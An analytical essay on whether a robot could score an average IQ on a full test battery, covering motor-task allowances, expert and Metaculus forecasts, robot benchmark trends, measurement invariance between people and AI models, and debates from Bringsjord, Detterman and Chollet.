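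But the allowance works for people because psychologists know how their abilities usually go together. A paralysed person who does well on the other visual subtests would probably have done well on Block Design with working hands. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI models, and the 2024 scores give reason not to assume it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10, which is average, on Figure Weights but only 2 on Visual Puzzles, although people solve both by looking at pictures of shapes and choosing among answers.

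A robot is also often slow because it takes long to decide what to do, not because it moves slowly. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid benchmark, according to Laurente-Ticong, the simulated robot spent only a small part of each session moving, and the real arms in the bottle trials also lost much of their time waiting for the model. *Neurocognition, cerebellar functions and psychiatric features in spinocerebellar ataxia type 34* leaves out time bonuses, which makes sense for a person with a movement disorder. Leaving them out for a robot that is waiting for its model would excuse slow thinking, and processing speed is one of the abilities the test is supposed to measure.

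Whether the allowance is fair therefore depends on the claim. A score without motor tasks is reasonable evidence of how well a model can reason about pictures, but it can't show that a machine matches people on a test that includes handling objects, because it leaves out the subtests that measure handling.

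## What experts and forecasters expect

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a forecast of when a robot will get an average score on a full IQ test battery. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AI and IQ tests, but neither requires a robot. *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher* (2020) is about a Mensa admission test, and the median date from 105 forecasters was January 2026. The other is about when a model will first exceed an IQ of 130 on a test that wasn't in its training data. Only ten people answered, and their median was April 2026. If GPT-5.6 really scored 136 on Tracking AI's private puzzles, that median was off by a few months at most.

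The forecasts closest to the hands-on part of an IQ test are about building LEGO sets, assembling a model car and doing well on robot benchmarks.

### Assembling any LEGO set

The research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, it asked when AI would be able to build any LEGO set by following the instructions, with a robot that nobody had designed specially for the job. The survey also told respondents about a robot that had recently learned to join single large LEGO pieces.

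*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 35 people estimated when AI would be able to assemble LEGO sets. Their median answer was 8.4 years, or autumn 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that collected about 250 estimates per task. Respondents still gave AI at least a 50% chance of assembling LEGO sets within ten years, or by 2033.

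The LEGO forecast changed by only about five months between 2022 and 2023, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.69). Over the same year, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT may have changed their expectations about reasoning more than about handling objects, but the LEGO forecast's margin of error is wide enough to be consistent with a shift of a year or two.

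These medians also depend on how the researchers asked. They asked half of the respondents for the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. A person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both versions, but fixed dates tend to produce later forecasts. In 2023, the 50% date for machines outperforming people at everything was 17 years away when respondents named the years and 34 when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers combine the answers. If the LEGO answers in 2016 differed by the same factor, the median of 8.4 years could be a compromise between about 5.6 and 11.2.

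The 2023 survey found an even larger gap between forecasts for occupations and forecasts for tasks. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, forecasts about "all tasks" are weak evidence of when robots will handle objects well.

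The respondents were also mostly experts in machine learning, not robotics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues compared people who answered with people who didn't and found no sign of a strong bias, though researchers in industry were less likely to take part.

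Robots have made less progress with LEGO than the 2016 median forecast implied. In 2025, about a year after the forecast date, Generalist AI's *The Robots Build Now, Too* presented what the company believed was the first robot to assemble LEGO using a single trained system to turn camera images into movements. The robot had to choose each brick, turn it the right way and press it into place. The company warned that the skill would generalize only to a limited extent, and joining some bricks is much easier than building any set from its printed instructions.

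This does not quite prove the forecast wrong. A 50% chance means the event may well come later. A task also counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try, so a laboratory might have been able to reach the milestone without doing so.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more clearly wrong about laundry. Their median forecast was that AI would fold it as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee in 5.6 years, or by early 2022, which was before Google had built the first vision-language-action model. They also expected AI to assemble LEGO sets about 25 years before it matched the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. That order looks doubtful now that general models reason much better than they handle objects.

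Reaching the LEGO milestone would not guarantee a good score on Block Design either. A LEGO set takes more planning and has many more kinds of pieces, but its bricks lock together, and the survey question has no time limit, so a robot could take a whole day to finish.

### The model car on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has attracted far more forecasters than the IQ questions. To count, a system must do well on written tests of knowledge and programming and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by exchanging text, images and audio. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the criteria, the system may use any "appropriate actuators", receives instructions that a person could read, and needs to succeed only once.

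The car is probably harder to build than a Block Design pattern, but the conditions are easier. The robot can have hands made for the job and can keep trying until it succeeds, whereas an examiner gives each pattern once and allows only a minute or two.

The median date for the whole question has moved back and forth:

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
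| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | |

The first two rows come from Metaculus itself and the third from Longterm Wiki. The last row comes from Metaculus's list of questions, which showed about 1,900 forecasters on 26 July 2026.

One system has to meet every condition, so it would be inconsistent for forecasters to expect the car condition to be met later than the full set. Their median for the car condition alone should therefore be October 2032 or earlier, and it could be much earlier if most of them think the Turing test will take longest. The July forecast came before GPT-6 Astra's robot results in September, so it does not show whether those results changed anyone's mind.

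The question was still open in July, nearly six years after Metaculus published it. No model in Robots' Last Exam finished a job with a two-armed robot, which suggests that assembling the model car that the question requires is still difficult.

Some people doubt that Metaculus' criteria for strong AGI are demanding enough. Traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet them would not deserve to be called generally intelligent. The market's creator will decide the outcome by personal judgement, so the figure partly reflects traders' guesses about one person's opinion.

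### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

A much faster timetable comes from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, the company combines results from many benchmarks into one rating per system. The ratings work like those of chess players. If system A has rating $R_A$ and system B has rating $R_B$, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

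$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2,051, and π0, the best system of October 2024, is rated about 1,250. The gap of roughly 800 points means GPT-6.2 Astra has about a 99% chance of getting the higher score.

Playground reports that the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Each doubling adds about 120 points to its lead over π0, because $400 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 120$.

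These are the odds that one system outscores another, not the odds that it completes a task, so doubling them doesn't mean doubling the robot's skill. If one system completed 12% of the trials on every benchmark and another completed 10%, the first would win every comparison and could build up a very large lead in rating, even though both failed about 90% of the trials.

Playground also reports that, on five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, the best system made no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, but its odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. This is encouraging for Block Design, because lack of precision was one of GPT-6 Astra's main weaknesses.

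The company then projects the trend a year ahead for the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. The best language model now finishes about one in ten of these tasks.

| | November 2026 | A year later at the two-year pace | A year later at the pace since September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 4 | about 9 in 10 |
| Time per finished task | 30 minutes | about 12 minutes | about 3 minutes |
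| Model cost per finished task | $115 | about $46 | about $12 |

The projected gains in time and cost come entirely from failing less often. If an attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average time per finished task is

$$T = \frac{t}{p}$$

With *T* at 30 minutes and *p* at 0.1, each attempt now takes about three minutes. With *p* at 0.9 and attempts of the same length, the robot would finish a task every 3.3 minutes. The robot in the most optimistic column therefore succeeds more often than today's, but each attempt takes just as long.

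Speed matters a great deal on an IQ test. RoboDojo-RC tasks are not Block Design items, but a robot that took three minutes to complete a Block Design pattern would miss the time limit even if it made no mistakes. Playground's projection doesn't include faster movement or decisions. Better controls, such as Robocurve's, could also save time.

### Whether the pace will hold

The difference between the two projections depends on about twelve weeks of data. Over a year, the odds of success would grow about 1,350-fold if they doubled every five weeks, but only about fivefold if they doubled every five months. Playground converts these odds cautiously, since an 81-fold rise is enough to go from succeeding at one task in ten to nine in ten, but the faster trend has little support.

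Only six systems have led the index since September, and the first four had similar ratings. After about nine weeks, the leader was only 36 points above GPT-6 Astra. The top rating then rose 281 points in eight days in November, as first Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead, leaving GPT-6.2 Astra 317 points above GPT-6 Astra. A trend line drawn just before those eight days would have shown the odds doubling roughly every seven months, slower than the old pace. The data fit a sudden jump at least as well as steady exponential growth.

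The jump seems to be real. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models also did much better than their early September predecessors in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, released two days after Playground's projection. Laurente-Ticong lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 29.1 points, about half the score of version 5.2. All the models still had trouble grasping objects.

Whether more jumps will follow depends on what caused this one. Language models that are better at programming usually control robots better, but Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores. Playground believes that AI laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it admits that public results can't confirm this. If it is right, the laboratories may have made the easiest gains first. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, improved a lot at coding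 but gained only 70 points on the index, so the acceleration mostly comes from two companies.

Some of the gain may also come from the harness, the software through which a model controls the robot. The new leaders control robots by writing code, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to choose one gripper position at a time in its first *RoboDojo* trials. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that on a simulated benchmark from Nvidia, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 66.3% of trials when it controlled the robot directly and in 74.8% when it worked in a continuous coding session. The coding session cost about $36 per success, compared with about $2 for direct control. A better harness does make robots more useful, but developers can get the gain from the same improvement only once.

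Playground also has a commercial interest, because it invites developers to have their models evaluated and benefits from attention to robot rankings. Its account is more credible than pure promotion because it reports that robots are still slow and expensive and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Still, an outside group should check the ratings before anyone relies on the five-week figure. Understanding Robots, which examined the benchmarks in October, says that its author doesn't know how quickly robots are improving and doubts that anyone else does.

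### OpenAI's bet on general models

OpenAI seems to expect progress in robotics to come from its general models. According to unwire.hk, the company closed its separate robotics team in November and moved the researchers into its main research group. At the start of the year, the researchers had expected video-generating models to be the best basis for robots, but they later found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

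Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the change means that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem. But like Zeyu Shen, he thinks robots will still need small onboard models. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs a robotics company, points out that robotics firms have gained factory experience that AI laboratories may lack. Pete Florence, who also works in the industry, thinks it is too early to say which kind of model will lead in the long run.

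The reorganization is weak evidence about how soon robots will improve, because OpenAI also had financial reasons for it. The company reportedly lost $10.9 billion on operations in its latest quarter and had already cut other projects. OpenAI denies that it is retreating from robotics and says it is developing its own humanoid robot, which chief executive Sam Altman hopes to show publicly in 2027. A demonstration would be more informative if outsiders chose the tasks and timed the robot.

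## Whether IQ scores measure the same thing in machines as in people

A person's IQ score supports some reasonable guesses about what else they can do. A machine's score of 100 would support the same guesses only if the test measured the same ability in the same way in machines and people. Nobody appears to have checked this for a whole IQ battery.

### What an IQ of 100 predicts about a person

In people, scores on two different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. A correlation of 0.5 is a fairly loose link, but a total predicts better than any of its parts. If seven subtests all correlate at *ρ* with each other and with an eighth, their total correlates with the eighth at

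$$r = \frac{7\rho}{\sqrt{7 + 42\rho}}$$

With *ρ* = 0.5, this is about 0.66. For a person with an IQ of 100, the best guess is a scaled score of 10 on the eighth subtest, and about two-thirds of such people should score between roughly 8 and 12.

IQ scores also predict outcomes in people's lives. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the general factor, g, as a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health. It also cites evidence that estimates of g from different test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, so a person's estimate depends little on which good battery they take.

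Predicting a subtest score from IQ can fail badly for a machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated WAIS-5 IQ of 100, based on seven subtests that don't include Visual Puzzles or Information. The best guess for its score on each of those two would therefore be 10, but it scored 2 on Visual Puzzles and 19 on Information. Fewer than one in a thousand people with an IQ of 100 should score as far from 10 as the model did on either subtest.

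### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests, mainly because nobody has established measurement invariance. They use a definition that the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993. Let *X* be the scores on a test, *ξ* the ability it is supposed to measure and *k* the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every level of ability *y*,

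$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, k) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where *F* is the distribution of scores. In other words, two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they come from.

Psychologists usually check this by adding an intercept, $\alpha_i$, to Spearman's model of a subtest score:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept is the expected score when *ξ* is zero. As in Spearman's version, $\lambda_i$ is the loading, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. If only the loadings are equal in both groups, the test has metric invariance, and the same difference in ability produces the same difference in scores. Comparing a machine's score directly with a person's requires equal intercepts too. Meredith's full definition also requires $\varepsilon_i$ to behave the same way in both groups.

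Suppose a short test consists of Matrix Reasoning and Digit Span, and people's expected scores are 10 + 2.4*ξ* and 10 + 2.1*ξ* (invented figures), where *ξ* is ability in standard deviations from the human average. A person of average ability (*ξ* = 0) is expected to score 10 on each subtest, for a total of 20.

A second test-taker has the digits written on a card, which adds 6 points to Digit Span at any level of ability. The expected total is now 26 + 4.5*ξ*. This test-taker also gets 20, so *ξ* is −1.33, around the 9th percentile, with scores of 6.8 on Matrix Reasoning and 13.2 on Digit Span. The second test-taker is therefore far below average in ability but has the same total as the first, whose ability is average. A language model that can look back at the digits in its prompt has this kind of advantage.

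In the example, the loadings are the same and only one intercept differs, so an examiner who knew about the card could subtract 6 points. If the loadings differ, no fixed correction will work.

Loadings describe how scores vary together, so estimating them takes many test-takers. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the test-taker is inventive. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in people, so the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

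This experiment provides little evidence about IQ tests, and it isn't a fair comparison even for personality. The 470 people differ from each other in lasting ways, whereas 100 runs of one model differ only because the model picks words partly at random. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 questions. Treating each AI model as one test-taker avoids this problem, but then it isn't clear which models make up the population. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, many of them variants of the same few.

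### General factors in AI benchmark scores

Several researchers have nevertheless looked for a general factor across AI models. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73.

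Later studies found factors that were even more dominant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes an analysis of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer analysed 19 models on five. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with complete results for 96 model configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings.

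| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Typical studies of people | | | 40–50% |

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Half of Ilić and Gignac's tests had at least 300 questions, more than a person could answer without getting tired, and longer tests measure more reliably. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than an IQ battery. None measured spatial ability, so a strong general factor on these tests doesn't imply that a model good at reading would be good at Block Design.

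The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for keeping them. Zhu mentions an analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight. Krakauer suggests that the general factor is breaking up as companies build models specialized for reasoning, citing a fall in the first factor's share from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Zhu found a dominant factor in a much larger and more recent sample.

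### Size, data and release date

A more serious objection is that the correlations may come from how companies build AI models. Newer models tend to be larger and train on more data, which improves almost every score at once. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and companies try to improve their models' results on well-known benchmarks.

Mixing old and new models can produce a high correlation even if the two abilities have nothing to do with each other. Suppose half the models are old and average 30% on both of two benchmarks, while the other half are new and average 70%. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's score on one benchmark reveals nothing about its score on the other. With *d* for the gap between the generations and *s* for the standard deviation within each, the correlation across all models is

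$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{s^2 + d^2/4} = \frac{400}{100 + 400} = 0.8$$

This is nearly the same as the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data. The same thing would happen if a psychologist put six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds in one sample. IQ norms avoid the problem by comparing people only with others their age.

A model's size and release date explain some of the pattern but not all. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Controlling for model size lowered it to 0.48, about the same as between mental tests in people. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but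 the sample was too small to rule out the possibility that the share did not change.

It is also debatable whether to remove the effects of model size and release date, because, as Zhu points out, later models are partly better because of real progress. Psychologists have a similar argument about people. Some think g is a single capacity that causes good performance on every test, and others think it only summarizes many overlapping skills. IQ can predict a person's performance under either theory.

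Zhu's study also comes closest to testing predictive validity for AI. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that a model carries out with software tools. For each of the four, a simple average of a model's other eleven scores was used as the predictor. These averages explained 77% of the variation in the four benchmarks, whereas release date and size explained 46%. So a general score carries useful information about a model. But Zhu predicted benchmark scores, not performance in a real job, and the eleven predictors included the other three work benchmarks.

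None of these studies tests invariance between people and machines, because they analysed only the machines' scores. A general factor among AI models could have quite different loadings and intercepts from the human one.

In the 2024 WAIS-IV results, the verbal and perceptual indexes correlate at about 0.5 across the six models that took the picture subtests. This is similar to how mental tests correlate in people, though six models are far too few for a reliable estimate. But the models' average verbal index was 136 and their average perceptual index was 57. No single level of g could produce both averages if the human loadings and intercepts applied.

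The subtests themselves may still be valid for machines. Verbal and visual ability are partly separate in people too, and the models may have been excellent at one and terrible at the other. In that case, each index could be comparable with a person's.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving an IQ test to an AI model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had stopped working. They argue that test designers choose and weight questions using data from people, so the weights may not suit anything else. The ability the tests measure may also be specific to humans, shaped by having a body and living among other people.

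Their point about weights also applies to AI benchmarks. MMLU, a popular knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average over all the questions. A company could raise a model's score by training it on legal texts, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adds that developers can study the tasks in a human test and program the solutions, as Evans did with ANALOGY. Chollet wants researchers to use psychologists' methods to design new tests for AI, and to measure how well a system acquires new skills rather than what it already knows. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise favour tests that could compare people, animals and machines. They suggest using programs to generate new problems and working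 out each problem's difficulty from theory rather than from how many people solve it.

Other researchers think human tests are still useful. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new IQ battery for computers. In the harder version of his challenge, nobody could add data or algorithms once the questions were known, which would prevent the kind of cheating Chollet describes. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue that norms let researchers compare AI models directly with people, follow their progress and find gaps between their abilities. They also see value in tests designed for AI.

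Much of this disagreement goes away when the claim is narrow enough. The claim "This model defined more words correctly than 98% of people" describes only a set of answers, so it can be true without measurement invariance. A very low score on Picture Completion was also useful in 2024, because it revealed a weakness that didn't show in the verbal scores. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking AI models. They object to inferring a human trait from a score, or using it to predict performance on tasks that the model hasn't tried. This objection is convincing for a full-scale IQ, since the main reason to calculate one is to predict other abilities.

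### What Block Design would measure in a robot

Giving the machine a body makes the test conditions more like a person's, but it also adds new reasons for a low score. A simple model of a Block Design score is

$$X = \alpha + \lambda_s s + \lambda_v v + \lambda_m m + \varepsilon$$

where *s* is spatial reasoning, *v* is the quality of vision and *m* is motor control. The contribution of each ability to the differences between test-takers depends on its loading and on how much the test-takers differ in it. Among most adults, *v* and *m* hardly vary, so the score mostly reflects *s*.

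Robots differ from one another in motor control much more than people do. Suppose, leaving out vision and luck, that spatial reasoning and motor control have equal loadings and that spatial reasoning has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If motor control has a standard deviation of 0.2 in people, it accounts for 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the variance in their scores. If it has a standard deviation of 3 in robots, it accounts for 9/10, or 90%. Score differences would then mainly reflect spatial reasoning among people but motor control among robots, even though the loadings were identical.

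The test-taker is also harder to define. In Robocurve's bottle trials, new controls alone changed a model's results, so a Block Design score would measure the model, software, cameras and arm together.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that separates these causes in a robot. One way to do it would be to use patterns of equal difficulty under four conditions:

| Condition | What the decision-maker sees | Who decides | What moves the blocks |
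|---|---|---|---|
| On screen | Clean images | AI model | Software |
| Human hands | The robot's camera images | AI model | A person following instructions |
| Robot | The robot's camera images | AI model | The robot |
| Remote control | The robot's camera images | A person | The robot |

The on-screen blocks would have to be cubes the model can turn over, because dragging ready-made red and white squares into place is an easier task. The person moving the real blocks would have to follow instructions such as "turn the cube on the left a quarter-turn clockwise" literally, even when they were obviously wrong. Otherwise that person would be doing some of the spatial reasoning for the model.

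Suppose the model builds 90% of the patterns correctly on screen, 81% with human hands and 27% with the robot. If the causes of failure are independent, the success rates multiply:

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.33 \approx 0.27$$

The first factor covers reading the pattern and planning, the second seeing real cubes through the cameras, and the third moving them. In this example, the robot's low score would come almost entirely from problems with movement. If a person operating the robot by remote control could build 85% of the patterns, the cameras and gripper would be good enough, and the problem would be how the model used them. Butter-Bench made a similar comparison between people and AI models with its wheeled robot.

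However, the causes may not be independent. A robot that sees well can notice a crooked cube and straighten it, so better vision could make up for clumsy movement. To test this, the researchers could add a condition in which the robot moves the blocks but software gives the model their exact positions. If success rose from 27% to much more than 30%, poor vision would be causing some of the apparent motor failures.

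Such an experiment would need many attempts to detect small effects. Reliably telling a success rate of 81% from one of 90% takes about 240 attempts per condition, while about a dozen are enough to tell 27% from 81%. The researchers would also have to time the model's decisions separately from the movements.

Machines are easier to test than people in one respect, because a model could attempt the same pattern in every condition. A person remembers a pattern after building it once, but a model can start each attempt with no memory of the last, as long as the software doesn't save the model's notes.

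People would also have to take the on-screen and human-hands versions, with different people in each condition. Describing how to turn a cube may be harder for everyone than turning it. Without human results, the researchers couldn't tell whether a lower score in the human-hands condition came from the robot's cameras or from the task itself.

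## Whether passing would show general intelligence

If a robot scored 100 on an IQ test using its own cameras and hands, people would disagree about whether it was generally intelligent, partly because they have different claims in mind. One claim is that passing is necessary for general intelligence, meaning that every generally intelligent system would pass. Another is that passing is sufficient, meaning that only generally intelligent systems could pass. A third is that passing is only evidence, which makes general intelligence more likely but doesn't prove it.

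An IQ of 100 can't be necessary for general intelligence, because about half of all people score lower and hardly anyone thinks they lack it. The other two claims are harder to judge.

### Psychometric AI

Bringsjord and Schimanski, who presented PERI, made the strongest claim for tests. Their thesis, Psychometric AI, first defined something as intelligent if and only if it excels at every established, validated test of intelligence. They then decided that intelligence tests alone were too narrow, and added tests of creativity, mechanical ability and other mental skills, including one in which people list unusual uses for tin cans. Under the revised definition, AI research is the attempt to build systems that do at least solidly on all such tests.

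The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A test that psychologists have validated reveals a real mental ability.
2. The validated tests together cover the abilities that make up intelligence.
3. A machine that does well on all of them therefore has those abilities.

Bringsjord and Schimanski saw giving AI systems intelligence tests as an extension of the Turing test, because both replace a vague question about thinking with a test that has a clear result. In 2003 no program could converse better than a toddler, so passing for a person in conversation was too distant a goal, but engineers could work through a test battery one subtest at a time.

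One objection is that engineers can prepare a machine for tests they already know. Bringsjord and Schimanski answered that they wanted PERI to pass validated tests it had never seen. Another objection is that a machine with perfect scores wouldn't resemble a person. They replied that engineers could easily make a high-scoring machine do worse.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Psychologists validate their tests on people, and without measurement invariance a test may not measure the same ability in a machine. It is also hard to show that the tests cover all of intelligence. Bringsjord and Schimanski themselves left open whether people would call a robot that excelled at every test a genius or conclude that human intelligence goes beyond what tests can measure.

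Still, "all tests" is a far higher standard than a full-scale IQ of 100, which a machine could reach with excellent verbal scores even if it couldn't handle objects.

### Detterman's challenge

Just after IBM's program Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, proposed a new IQ battery for computers, with rules on how programmers could prepare them. At the easier level, programmers could supply data and algorithms for organizing it. At the harder level, they had to supply every algorithm before any data, and the computer had to organize the information for itself, as a person does. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, report that Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed the harder level.

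Today's general models come fairly close to meeting this condition. Their developers write a training procedure, and the model organizes a huge amount of text and pictures without anyone writing rules for a particular subtest. The models don't fully meet the condition, because developers also adjust their methods after seeing how a model performs. A robot would clearly fail it if engineers read the test manual and then trained a new policy for the cubes.

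Dowe and Hernández-Orallo objected that such a battery might work like a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Suppose the experts choose items that the average person can solve and current programs can't. As programmers improve their programs, the experts replace the items that programs can now solve. After a few rounds, the experts are choosing items because they separate people from machines, whether or not they measure intelligence. For example, reading distorted letters once separated people from machines well, but few people would have called it a good intelligence test.

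The objection is convincing if experts keep rewriting the battery, but much weaker if they write it once without first trying the items on machines.

### The lesson of a small program

Dowe had a particular program in mind. Sanghi and Dowe's program, which averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. Their argument is a simple counterexample:

1. The program got an average score on some IQ tests.
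2. The program wasn't intelligent.
3. An average score on an IQ test is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program earned all its points, apart from lucky guesses, on just two kinds of item: filling in a missing letter or number, and finding letters that complete two words. It would have failed most of the WAIS. The example shows that tests with a few familiar formats can't be trusted, but it doesn't show that every possible battery is insufficient.

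The same program caused trouble for a more carefully designed test. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had published the C-test, in which people continue sequences. The difficulty of an item is roughly the length of the shortest program *p* that generates the sequence *x*:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ generates } x\,\}$$

The sequence 7, 10, 13, 16 is easy because a short rule, "start at 7 and keep adding 3", produces it. The test used sequences that needed between 7 and 14 instructions, since those needing fewer looked trivial and those needing more were very hard for people. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on IQ tests, but Sanghi and Dowe's program did slightly better than people. So a program that can do almost nothing else can score highly on a test, even if the test defines difficulty precisely and ranks people much as an IQ test does.

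Choosing the items that depend most on g wouldn't solve the problem. Arithmetic depends relatively little on g in people and is easy for machines. Continuing a series depends heavily on g, but machines can do that well too. Reading distorted letters probably depends very little on g, yet it was hard for machines in 2012. How much a task depends on g in people is therefore a poor guide to whether a narrow program can do it.

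Instead of IQ tests, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo proposed universal tests, which would assume as little as possible about the test-taker and adapt to any level of ability. But in early trials, some simple algorithms scored better than people on a varied set of randomly generated tasks that were new to them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had rejected IQ tests because of the same problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later recommended combining existing kinds of problem into new ones, so that programmers couldn't write a separate routine for each.

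### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper offers an explanation for why narrow programs keep passing tests. His argument can be put in three steps:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at any known task by building in knowledge or giving it more practice.
2. Skill gained in this way may not help with other tasks.
3. A high score therefore doesn't reveal intelligence unless the testers allow for knowledge and practice.

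Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Suppose two robots both copy 90% of Block Design patterns correctly, one after practising on ten patterns and the other after ten thousand. Their scores are the same, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first robot is far more intelligent by this definition.

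*Defining Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai, makes a similar distinction, concluding that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply because it requires measuring a test-taker's prior knowledge and experience. An adult who sees the cubes for the first time has been handling objects for decades, while a language model has never held anything but has read more than any person could. There is no agreed way to compare these two kinds of experience, so the comparison of efficiency depends partly on what the testers decide to count.

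### What happened to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, which runs them, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all the games.

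In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. The table shows the model's scores in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
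|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

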